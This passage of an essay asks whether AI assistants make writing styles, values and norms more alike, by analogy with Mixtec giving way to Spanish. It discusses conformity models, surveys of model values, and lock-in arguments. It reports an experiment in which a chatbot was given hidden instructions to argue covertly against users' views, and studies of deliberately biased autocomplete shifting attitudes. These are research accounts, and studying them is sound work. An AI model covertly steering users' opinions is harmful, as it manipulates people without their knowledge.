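For Tomás that is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55%. For his colleague it is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 25%. The gap between them has shrunk from 60 points to 30. In general, the gap shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size and stays there, so the writers become identical only if λ is 1. This is milder than the outcome of the tipping-point model of language competition, where one language loses all its speakers.

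Now suppose the company keeps retraining the assistant on what the two of them write, in equal amounts. The assistant's rate settles where it equals the average of theirs:

q = ½[(0.5 × 80 + 0.5q) + (0.5 × 20 + 0.5q)] = 25 + 0.5q

This gives q = 50%, so Tomás ends at 65% and his colleague at 35%. Retraining has moved the norm from 30% to 50%, but the gap is still 30 points. So when everyone conforms equally, feedback changes whose style people move toward, but by itself it doesn't make them more alike than a fixed assistant would. If 90% of the training text came from people like the colleague, the norm would settle at 26%, and Tomás would end at 53%.

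People who resist conforming have more influence on the norm. If Tomás feels a strong pull to conform (λ = 0.8) and his colleague a weak one (λ = 0.2), the retrained assistant settles at 32%, much nearer her preference than his, even though they supply equal amounts of text. He ends at about 42% and she at 22%. A group whose members feel they must sound like the majority to be taken seriously would therefore have less influence on the norm than its share of the text suggests.

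The model leaves out some of what worries Sourati and colleagues, because its assistant faithfully reproduces the average of its training text, while real language models over-represent what is already common. It also gives each writer only one style, so it can't represent someone who can write like the assistant in a report and like herself in a letter to her sister, as the students in the American experiment apparently could.

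The preferred rates also never change, which matters more for the comparison with language loss. Suppose instead that children prefer whatever rate their parents ended with, and that the assistant stays at 30%. Tomás's children would start from 55% and end at 42.5%, while his colleague's would start from 25% and end at 27.5%. The gap would halve in every generation, from 60 points to 30, then 15, then 7.5. Thejaswi and colleagues don't model generations, so their finding that some diversity survives applies only while people's preferences stay fixed.

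### What personalised assistants change

An assistant that learns from its own user pulls less towards a common norm. In the model, a number ρ gives the share of each update that comes from the user's own writing, with the rest coming from everyone's. The gap between two writers then shrinks to

(1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ)

times its original size. If ρ is 0, this is the same as for a shared assistant. If ρ is 1, the assistant ends up writing just as its user prefers to, and the gap doesn't shrink at all. The table gives the results for Tomás and his colleague, with λ at 0.5 throughout and both contributing equally to any retraining.

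| Assistant | Assistant's final rate | Tomás | His colleague | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Shared and fixed | 30% | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
| Shared and retrained | 50% | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Personalised, ρ = 0.5 | 60% for him, 40% for her | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Personalised, ρ = 1 | 80% for him, 20% for her | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers with ten features over 200 steps. Diversity fell at first in every version and then levelled off. With personalised assistants, the final diversity was about three times as high when ρ was 1 as when it was 0. The writers and features are invented, and the researchers chose the settings to illustrate the equations, so the results aren't a forecast of what will happen to real people.

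Personalisation also preserves only the habits a user already has. If children inherited their parents' final rates, an assistant with ρ at 0.5 would still reduce the gap by a third in each generation. An assistant that had learned Tomás's habits perfectly would keep him different from his colleague, but it wouldn't expose either of them to the other's way of writing.

### Why people may conform more than is good for all

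So far λ has been a given. Thejaswi and colleagues next let each writer choose it, and weigh three things: the reward for writing close to the assistant's norm (b), the discomfort of writing unlike oneself (c), and the pleasure of being different from other writers (θ). They assume that the assistant stays fixed and that each writer differs from its norm in an unrelated way. If all writers feel the same about these things, each will choose

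λ = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c)

The choice that would be best for the whole group is

λ = (b − 2θ)/(b − 2θ + c)

with λ at 0 whenever the top line is negative. Suppose b is 3 and both c and θ are 1. Each writer chooses a λ of 2/3, while 1/2 would be best for the group. They keep a third of their difference from the norm when everyone would be happier if they kept half. If b were only 1.5, each would choose 1/3, although the group would be better off if nobody conformed at all.

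The second formula has 2θ because both people lose when a difference between them disappears. When Tomás drops his questions about the family, his colleague's brisk openings stop being distinctive too, but he doesn't count her loss when he decides. Someone who refuses to conform still loses when everyone else conforms. Families who switch to Spanish have a similar effect on those who don't.

If people don't value being different, θ is 0, the two formulas give the same result, and conforming is just useful standardisation. The result also depends on which side effects the model includes. A standard style makes a text easier for other people to read, and if that benefit were large enough, writers might conform too little. Thejaswi and colleagues propose following real writers over time to estimate how strongly they conform. Until someone does that, we can use the equations to see how over-conformity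 might arise, but we can't tell whether it has.

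## Do AI assistants move people toward the same values?

AI assistants express a fairly narrow set of values unless someone asks for different ones. They can change people's political opinions in conversations designed to persuade, but in everyday use they seem to shift opinions very little. Researchers have hardly studied whether assistants weaken deeper norms, such as duties to parents. The idea that small effects build up over time rests mainly on mathematical models.

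### Which values assistants express

The World Values Survey showed national values already diverging before AI assistants arrived. Researchers often try to measure a model's values by giving it questions from this survey, and they commonly reduce ten of the questions to two scores. One score runs from traditional to secular values and covers religion, obedience and family norms. The other runs from "survival", a concern with economic and physical security, to "self-expression", which includes tolerance, gender equality and political participation. The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map plots countries on these two scores.

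Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues that had placed five GPT models close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries on a map of cultural values. They tested twelve models, most of them small, from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all fell in its self-expression half. Their exact positions mean little, though, because a friendlier or more combative tone in the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other.

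Newer and larger models can describe a society quite well when the question names it. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked four models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, how a population would divide among the possible answers. When the question mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units away from the real position of the average country. The world average would have been 0.40 away, so the models were not defaulting to a neutral middle. When the question named the country, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24.

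These descriptions are somewhat out of date. The survey they matched best was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of the change.

A model's survey answers may not show what it would recommend to someone with a problem. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on 225 short dilemmas, each with two defensible options. The models chose the more emancipative or secular option about 76% of the time in family dilemmas, compared with 58% in dilemmas about work. They also chose it more often when judging someone else's behaviour (80%) than when acting for a user (57%). The scores are better for comparing models with one another than with people, and in many of the family dilemmas that option may have been the more sensible one. Still,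 the models gave some of their most one-sided answers about family life, where parents pass on most norms.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts survey respondents into five types and finds current models closest to the smallest, which accounts for 10.5% of people. That type puts great weight on power and on directing one's own life. The emphasis on power is hard to reconcile with the cultural map, where models appear tolerant, so the results clearly depend on the questions asked. Both methods suggest that the models' default values are unusual among people.

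Switching to another company's assistant may not expose a user to very different views. *IssueBench* (2025) tested an earlier generation of models with about 2.5 million writing requests and found that they all had very similar leanings on the vast majority of issues. Users could get the models to take any side on most issues, but the strongest default leanings were harder to change.

### Whether the language of the question matters

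Most of the evidence suggests that assistants do not take on the values of whichever language they are using. If they did, Tomás would get one moral outlook in Spanish and another in Mixtec, and a good Mixtec assistant would help to protect Mixtec norms.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic, a model argued for a position, argued against it, and wrote neutrally, and the researchers measured where the neutral text fell between the two sides. Most of the variation was unsystematic and came from small changes in the wording of the request. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%, but the shifts between languages did not match cultural values any better than chance. On gender, immigration and climate change, all the models favoured the same side.

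*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) similarly finds that changing the language shifts a model's position on a political compass, but ideologies keep roughly the same places relative to one another. The models seem to organize political views the same way in every language.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss national votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a small minority language of the Alps. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, but Mistral did so on only 50%. Mistral answered yes to 17% of the questions in German. In Romansh, it refused to answer 42% of the questions and said yes to 82% of the rest. This difference seems more likely to come from Mistral's poor Romansh than from views particular to Romansh speakers.

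*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of bringing a model closer to a country's values, using 101 survey questions and 13 language-country pairs, such as Spanish and Mexico. The table shows how much of the gap between a model's default answers and people's real answers each method closed, averaged over all pairs. A negative figure means the model's answers moved further from people's.

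| Method, with Mexico as the example | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in Spanish | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
| Add "I am from Mexico" | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| Add "Answer as if you are from Mexico" | 9% | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| Ask how someone from Mexico would answer | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

These percentages understate what the models can do, because each model had to pick a single answer, and no single answer could close the whole gap when a country's people are spread over several. That probably explains part of the contrast with Daryani and colleagues, who asked for the spread. But a person who wants advice usually gets one answer, and the table suggests that someone who writes in Spanish, or even mentions being Mexican, gets something close to the default. Naming the country would help Tomás only so much anyway, because the Mexican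 average may be a poor guide to a Mixtec village. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that such instructions tend to capture a group's average view rather than its variety, and sometimes reproduce outsiders' stereotypes of it.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

An assistant's values matter for human diversity only if they affect its users. AI systems can persuade people who sit down to discuss an issue. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, mainly because they supplied more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

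Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with most of ChatGPT's features, including web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but at the end, one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

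Eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 0.034 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, that is 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the subject, even though the researchers paid people to hold ten conversations a week and added features to steer them towards economic topics. When the chatbot did raise it, the remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most chances to raise the subject heard its case more than twice as often as those who gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert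 chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Shifts in opinion can last. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favorable view of it. About 60% of the shift in opinion remained three weeks later.

However, an assistant can persuade people without making their views more alike. Velez and colleagues argued against whatever each person already thought, which pushed supporters and opponents towards each other. A commercial assistant with one slant would push everybody in the same direction. If everyone moved the same distance, their opinions would change but differ as much as before. Their views would converge only if the people furthest from the assistant's position moved the most, and there was no sign of that in the experiment. Covert persuasion had about the same effect however strong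 people's initial views were, and the open conversation had, if anything, less effect on people with the strongest views.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no evidence that AI persuasion is working in the real world, despite strong results in experiments.

### Assistants that finish people's sentences

A writing assistant suggests words while the user is composing an opinion. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) had people write about public issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The two experiments had 2,582 participants and covered issues including the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards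 the assistant's position, and most participants had not noticed any bias.

The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. This is about the size of the effect of the open conversation about basic income. Warnings about the bias made little difference.

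But the researchers deliberately biased the assistant and measured attitudes right after the task. *Reactive Writers* (2026) also uses an opinionated assistant, which it treats as an extreme case for study. The paper adds that even an assistant without an explicit opinion has to choose which examples and arguments to offer.

Ordinary models slant the texts they edit. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics while preserving the writer's meaning. Models from every family they tested still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example towards gun control and against atheism. These shifts only loosely matched the models' own stated opinions. When asked directly, for instance, the models spoke well of atheism. A survey of a model's values therefore doesn't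 reliably predict how the model will slant someone's writing.

### What political opinions can show about deeper norms

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. They expect even smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views. If covert argument hardly changes people's opinions on basic income, it seems unlikely to make them give up respect for elders, which they learned as children and which everyone around them expects.

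Such norms may weaken without any argument, though. Suppose Tomás sends part of his wages home because his parents and their neighbours count on it. He asks an assistant to help him plan a budget, and it lists the money for his parents under optional spending. He might then send less, even though the assistant has not tried to persuade him of anything and he would still say in a survey that children should support their parents. An experiment that measures only opinions would not detect this change. Hackenburg and colleagues did measure behaviour in one study, where AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity. But those conversations were again meant to persuade.

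Assistants also have more chances to influence people through everyday advice than through politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which politics, public policy and social issues together came up in about 5.75% of Americans' conversations with Claude, and elections or voting in 0.51%. Practical advice, by contrast, is the most common kind of request to ChatGPT. None of these experiments tested whether such advice changes what people do for their families or what they later teach their children.

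### How small shifts could add up

A slant too small to notice in one message could grow as people respond to one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues represent each opinion as a number x between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). An AI system with its own position A edits the opinion before others see it:

edited opinion = m·x + (1 − m)·A

Here m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives the edit. At each step, people combine the opinion they started with, which has weight w, and the edited opinions of the people they listen to, which have weight 1 − w. If everyone in a community listens equally to everyone else, and S is the average opinion at the start, the average settles at

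final average = [w·S + (1 − w)(1 − m)·A] / [1 − m(1 − w)]

Suppose a village and a city that never communicate differ on whether grown children should support their parents. The average opinion is 0.8 in the village and 0.2 in the city. Both use an AI system with A at 0.3 and m at 0.9, and w is 0.2 for everyone. A single edit moves the village's average to 0.75, but after many rounds the village settles at about 0.66 and the city at about 0.23. One edit narrows the gap between them by 10%, while the whole process narrows it by 29%, because people keep passing on opinions that the system has already shifted.

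In this example, the AI system edits every message and readers take the result at face value. But neighbours who have known each other for thirty years would probably give less weight to a polished post. Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on data from real social networks and found that small biases could grow in those networks too, but they did not observe people changing their minds.

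### The lock-in hypothesis

The feedback could also happen through model training. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn from those users again. They think this could, over time, leave a population with false beliefs that are hard to change.

In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes repeated observations, which contain random errors, and becomes more confident with each one. An assistant combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Users treat the report as independent evidence, but it includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The assistant then learns from their increased confidence.

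What happens next depends on trust. Let a be the weight the assistant gives to each user's belief, and b the weight each user gives to the assistant's, where 1 means taking the belief at its stated confidence. The group locks in on a false belief if

(number of users) × a × b > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so confidence grows fourfold each time it passes from the users to the assistant and back. New observations add only a steady amount, so the errors in the earliest observations soon outweigh anything people see later. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25, and the recycled confidence shrinks with each round trip, so the group finds the truth.

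The condition may not be easy to meet, even with a billion users. If the assistant treats all its users together as one person's worth of evidence, a is 1 divided by the number of users, and the condition becomes b > 1, meaning that each user would have to trust the assistant more than their own judgement. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give less weight to each voice as a group grows. The result also doesn't show how wrong the group will be. With many users, most of the early random errors would cancel out, and the group might lock in a belief very close to the truth.

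The larger problem with applying the model to moral diversity is that it assumes everyone is estimating the same quantity. People in the model end up agreeing even without lock-in, and only the accuracy of their shared answer is in doubt. Moral differences don't fit this assumption. For example, a village and a city that recognize different duties to parents are not making different errors about one number. The model is therefore better suited to studying shared factual mistakes than the loss of different ways of life.

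Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, which played people with opinions taken from Reddit. Each copy repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all the others' views, and on all four topics the group converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the copies to update their views after consulting the authority and specified how far to trust it.

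Their data on real use are more informative, but the results are mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. Over about a year, ideas about morality, politics and religion became less varied in messages to GPT-4 and more varied in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

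A new version might also change what people use a chatbot for, which would change the mix of topics without changing anyone's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies could run most easily.

### Do assistants widen the range of views people meet?

An assistant can explain positions that nobody in a user's family or town holds, and people may listen to it more calmly than to an opponent. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought it came from AI. They were also more willing to look for and share counterarguments, and felt less hostile to the other side.

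Other results partly support this. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, with no sign that AI could strengthen those beliefs. This is evidence against the fear that assistants will mainly harden people's existing views. Argyle (2025) found that persuasive AI messages made some people's views more moderate, but had weaker and less consistent effects on how they treated political opponents.

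Most of these experiments show people an opposing view, and evidence from everyday use suggests that this seldom happens on its own. Lower confidence is also ambiguous, since it could mean that someone has understood the other side or that a conviction has begun to weaken with nothing to replace it.

People can also encounter a wider range of views while the places they live become more alike. Tomás could learn from an assistant how families in Seoul or Lagos share their wages, which nobody in his village could have told him. But if young people in Seoul and Lagos get the same balanced answer as he does and they all act on it, the ways people treat their parents will become more similar across the three places, even though each person knows of more alternatives.

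## Where does the comparison with language loss hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for language choice. A bilingual person who gets better answers from an assistant in Spanish has much the same reason to use Spanish that Mateo had at work. The comparison holds less well for writing style, and poorly for moral and social norms, because people gain very little by agreeing with an assistant. AI could still make norms more alike, but probably through a different process from the one by which Mateo's family lost Mixtec.

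### The argument and its missing step

The case for expecting AI to erode diversity as Spanish eroded Mixtec runs like this:

1. Small languages decline because each speaker gains by switching to a dominant one.
2. AI assistants offer similar gains to people who conform to a dominant language, style or set of norms.
3. Much of the loss falls on other people and on later generations, so people conform more than is good for everyone.
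4. Diversity will therefore erode in the same way.

The evidence so far on whether AI is making cultures more alike is uneven, though some writers treat the question as settled. Mwesigwa (2025), for example, opens *Against 'softmaxing' culture* with "AI is flattening culture".

Even if the first three claims were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Mateo kept his Mixtec all his life, and the family lost it only when Lucía grew up without it. The conclusion therefore also requires that people keep their new habits after the reason for them has gone, and that their children start from those habits, which nobody has yet shown for AI.

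### Do people gain by conforming?

Speakers of small languages benefit from the dominant language mostly by learning it, not by giving up their own. These benefits only partly explain language loss, because shame, punishment and disease also caused it.

Tomás clearly benefits from asking an assistant about his goat in Spanish, though nobody knows how much more Spanish people speak because of such benefits. Writing in a standard style sometimes helps too, as when a scientist in Seoul gets her paper past a reviewer more easily. It is hard to find a similar benefit from adopting an assistant's moral views. Tomás gets equally good help with his budget whether or not he thinks he owes his parents part of his wages, and no employer checks what he thinks about it.

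But people can also converge without gaining anything by it. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where competitors write code for the same prediction task. Such programs often contain a seed, an arbitrary number that makes a random process repeatable. Hardly anyone thinks the choice of seed matters, and many programmers already used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions with a seed, the share that used 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% in May 2026.

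Burtch then measured similarity in two ways, by the words and symbols in the code and by what the code was meant to do. The programs became more alike in wording but not in approach, even among people who had competed since before ChatGPT. Variable names and routines for loading or plotting data converged most, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge. Burtch attributes this to competitors telling an assistant which method they want and leaving the details to it.

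I expect less variety to survive elsewhere, since Kaggle rewards people for trying something different. Even on Kaggle, approaches were somewhat more similar in contests with more machine-written code, though this link was only about half as strong as the link between machine-written code and similar wording.

On moral questions, the details people leave out may be what their parents would have taught them. Tomás may not think to mention that the money for his parents comes first, and the assistant's default then determines which expenses are optional in his budget. So the claim about gains fails for norms, but norms could still converge through defaults that nobody thinks to question.

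### Who bears the loss?

Each family that switches from Mixtec to Spanish makes Mixtec a little less useful to its neighbours. In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, a writer who conforms similarly makes everyone else less distinctive. They measure the damage with a "price of monoculture", the diversity that would be best for the group divided by the diversity that people choose.

Diversity in this measure depends on the square of the difference people keep. In the earlier example, writers kept a third of their difference from the norm when a half would have been best, so the price is

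(1/2)² ÷ (1/3)² = 2.25

The group would be more than twice as diverse if its members took one another into account. The loss of diversity can be far larger, but only if people care a lot about standing out and very little about sounding like themselves, which is an odd combination. Nobody has measured how much real writers care about either.

For some norms, it is easier to see the burden on others when people stop following them. If a third of households stop turning up for *tequio*, the communal labour of many Oaxacan towns, the rest have to do 50% more work to finish the same job, and some of them may then stop coming too.

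The loss to later generations is clearest for languages, since Lucía's children will never have the choice that Mateo had. It is less clear what children would lose if their parents had written all their emails in the same style. Chang cites an analysis of more than 880,000 texts in which AI rewriting kept the core content but weakened clues to the writer's identity. Language shift can have a similar result, as in parts of the Mixteca where the town assembly meets in Spanish but still runs by its old rules.

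### One childhood, many teachers

People rarely learn a language as well in adulthood as in childhood, and children usually depend on their parents to learn a small one. Italy has good data on this for its regional "dialects", most of which descend separately from Latin and differ from Italian much as small languages do. Istat, the national statistics office, surveyed their use in 2024 and published the results in *L'uso della lingua italiana, dei dialetti e delle lingue straniere* (2026). Among people aged 6 to 24 whose parents both used dialect at home, at least some of the time, 60.8% used it too, compared with 3.5% of those whose parents both mostly spoke Italian.

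People acquire norms in many more ways than they acquire languages. They learn norms from parents, schools, churches, friends and colleagues, and keep revising them as adults. Someone who grew up without a sense of duty to distant cousins can acquire one by marrying into a family that has it. This makes a norm harder to lose than a language through one generation's choices.

In another respect, norms are more vulnerable than languages, because some norms exclude each other. A child can speak both Mixtec and Spanish perfectly, but if Tomás puts a third of his wages towards a house, he can't send the same money to his parents.

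### Speed and control

Mexico's shift to Spanish took generations, while ChatGPT gained more than a billion users in about four years. That leaves communities much less time to notice a change and organise against it.

But a company can also change its assistant's instructions and give users the new version almost at once, whereas Charles III had too few teachers when he tried to impose Spanish in 1770. People's speech may change with the assistant, as the rise and fall of *delve* suggests. A quick correction doesn't restore variety, though, if everyone switches together to another word that the next model uses often.

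AI's effect on cultural and moral diversity depends partly on how a few firms design it. No small group had that kind of control over Mixtec. Governments could punish children for speaking it, but parents decided what to speak at home. A firm could make its assistant ask about local customs before giving family advice, but it could also spread a mistake to all its users. Burtch notes that audits usually check whether a recommendation is acceptable for the person who receives it, so they can't show what happens when a very large number of people follow the same one.

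### An assistant that speaks every language

Most Spanish speakers in Mexico never learned Mixtec, so Mixtec speakers had to learn Spanish. An AI assistant could in principle speak both equally well. If it did, Mixtec speakers would have no practical reason to switch to Spanish, and the strongest part of the comparison with language shift would fail.

Making AI assistants more fluent in minority languages could reduce the diversity of norms. A language border can preserve differences in attitudes, as it does between neighbouring Swiss villages, but good assistants seem to give much the same answers in every language. A fluent Mixtec assistant could therefore help a village keep its language while bringing in outside advice that the language barrier had previously limited.

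### Tipping points

In *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, a language dies out if its share of speakers is below a tipping point, but the averaging model of AI-assisted style has no tipping point. The models also differ in what happens when the pressure stops. Suppose Mixtec and Spanish came to have equal status in a town where 30% of people speak Mixtec. Mixtec's tipping point would drop to 50%, so it would still die out. In the averaging model, Tomás had gone from opening 80% of his messages with questions about the other person's family to 55%. If he stopped feeling any pull to conform, the share would rise to 60%, then 64%, and eventually return to 80%.

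His children might not, if they grew up thinking 55% was normal. So a style can disappear for good without a tipping point if children accept as normal what their parents settled for.

Other models of AI do have a threshold. In the one by Qiu and colleagues, it is a level of mutual trust. Simulated groups just below that level moved towards the truth, while every group just above it settled on a wrong answer. That model is about shared facts, but customs that depend on cooperation could also have a threshold. *Tequio*, for example, might survive a few absent households but collapse after a few more.

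### New variety

New languages form far too slowly to replace the ones that are disappearing, but slang can spread through a school in a week. People also invent styles, jokes and subcultures partly to set themselves apart. On Kaggle, the more ordinary programs became more alike in wording, while the most unusual ones stayed as unusual as before.

This is a strong reason to expect style to recover better than languages do. But new variety doesn't necessarily replace what people have lost. If a village gives up its rules for sharing water, new slang among its teenagers doesn't replace those rules. New subcultures also tend to spread across places. If two towns each gained the same ten subcultures, each town would become more varied, but the two would become more alike.

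### Printing, television and religion

Printing is another possible precedent besides language loss. It standardised writing long before it had much effect on speech. In 1490 William Caxton, England's first printer, told of a woman in Kent who did not understand a merchant's request for "eggs" because she called them "eyren". Over the next two centuries printers helped to settle English spelling, while people went on speaking their regional dialects. Printing also gave readers far more ideas to choose from, and Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, argues that writing itself greatly increased cultural variation. Burtch found similar wording but varied approaches, which fits this precedent well. However, AI assistants differ from printing presses in that they often supply the author's words instead of just reproducing them.

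Television is a closer comparison, because it brought outside voices into the home. *Language learning through TV* (2020) credits RAI, Italy's state broadcaster, with a fundamental role in spreading Italian among people who spoke only dialect. Schools and migration also spread Italian, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to television. Later figures, from Istat's *Lingua italiana, dialetti, lingue straniere* (2017) and the 2024 survey, show how slowly families switched to Italian.

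| Main language at home | 1987/88 | 2000 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Italian | 41.5% | 44.1% | 45.9% | 53.6% |
| Both Italian and dialect | 24.9% | 32.9% | 32.2% | about 28% |
| Mostly dialect | 32.0% | 19.1% | 14.1% | 9.6% |

People who stopped speaking mostly dialect seem at first to have largely switched to mixing dialect with another language. This mixed use held steady for fifteen years and could easily have been mistaken for stable bilingualism, but it has since declined. A levelling-off in the effects of AI might also be temporary.

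Television doesn't always replace what people already speak. According to EUI's *Foreign media, migration and language*, many Albanians improved their Italian by watching Italian television under communism while continuing to speak Albanian. In Glasgow, two features of London speech, including "fink" for "think", were already spreading among teenagers. In *Television can also be a factor in language change*, Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues (2013) found that teenagers who were strongly engaged with the London soap opera *EastEnders* used these features more. Local street style and friends in England also contributed, so television seems to have sped up a change that had other causes.

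The most worrying precedent for a change in norms comes from Brazil, where the Globo network's soap operas portrayed small families. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) compared areas that Globo reached at different times. Women in areas with Globo had significantly fewer children, and the effect was strongest among poorer women. The names parents gave their children suggested that the soap operas, rather than television in general, were responsible. Soap operas can have this effect without containing any argument for smaller families, and an AI assistant's defaults might shift norms in the same way.

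Jackson and Medvedev, however, see no clear evidence that watching foreign media leads people to accept foreign values, and they note that audiences often prefer programmes from their own country or region. Globo was Brazilian, and its viewers could recognise the lives it showed. Most AI assistants used in Mexico are foreign, but they answer in the user's language about the user's own problems, so in this respect they may be more like Globo than Hollywood.

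World religions show that norms can spread without a change of language. Friars in Mexico preached in Nahuatl and other local languages, and claimed to have baptised millions within about two decades of the conquest. Converts kept many older practices, but the Church's rules on marriage reached them centuries before most of their descendants spoke Spanish. An AI assistant fluent in Mixtec could spread outside norms in the same way. But religions also divide. Since the mid-twentieth century, many Tzotzil and Tzeltal speakers in Chiapas have left the Catholic Church for Protestant ones and kept their languages.

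### Could values become locked in?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. He thinks many moral views are still competing, but that advanced AI could let one set of values win and last for an extremely long time. This would be lock-in, where values persist because people no longer have the means to change them.

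MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how technology might keep a society's values from changing. A government could train a very capable AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AI in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design the next generation to share their views. In the past, values have changed partly because people died and their children disagreed with them, and these technologies could remove that source of change.

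Lost languages seldom return, which supports part of this worry by showing that people can permanently lose variety without anyone planning it. But languages are lost when people stop passing them on, while MacAskill's lock-in would require values to be passed on without fail. Mateo's family is evidence that parents' ways can vanish in a generation, which is almost the opposite of what MacAskill fears.

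A dominant language can also change and split after it has displaced the alternatives. Latin displaced most of the languages of the western Roman Empire, then broke up into Spanish, Italian, French and others. Norms may also be easier to revive than languages. Abrams and Strogatz assume that nobody adopts a language with no speakers, which is reasonable because there would be nobody to talk to. A moral or political idea can survive in books, as Athenian ideas about democracy did, and gain supporters many centuries later. A custom such as *tequio*, which needs a whole town to take part, would be harder to restart.

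In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill's book confuses a single power taking over the world and imposing its values with competition gradually leaving only the values that spread best. Language shift is mostly competition, though governments have often favoured one side, so it provides little evidence about an AI-enforced constitution. Religious persecution is a closer precedent. Forethought gives the example of the crusade of 1209–1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

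Hanson also doubts that immortality would keep values stable, because firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change their values greatly. MacAskill proposes checking each AI against a stored original to prevent such drift. Whether that would work depends on how reliably people can build and control such systems, and we can't settle that from the history of languages.

Schliesser thinks MacAskill pays too much attention to technology and too little to the institutions that keep values diverse. MacAskill's example of an open period is the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, and Schliesser points out that this was also the age of the Warring States, when no empire ruled. Blasi's reconstruction of language history, in which the number of languages fell fast as large states and empires expanded, gives Schliesser some support. If Schliesser is right, lock-in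 may depend more on how many independent powers control advanced AI than on how persuasive any one assistant is.

### Predictions that could tell the models apart

These models lead to different expectations about what will happen as people use assistants more.

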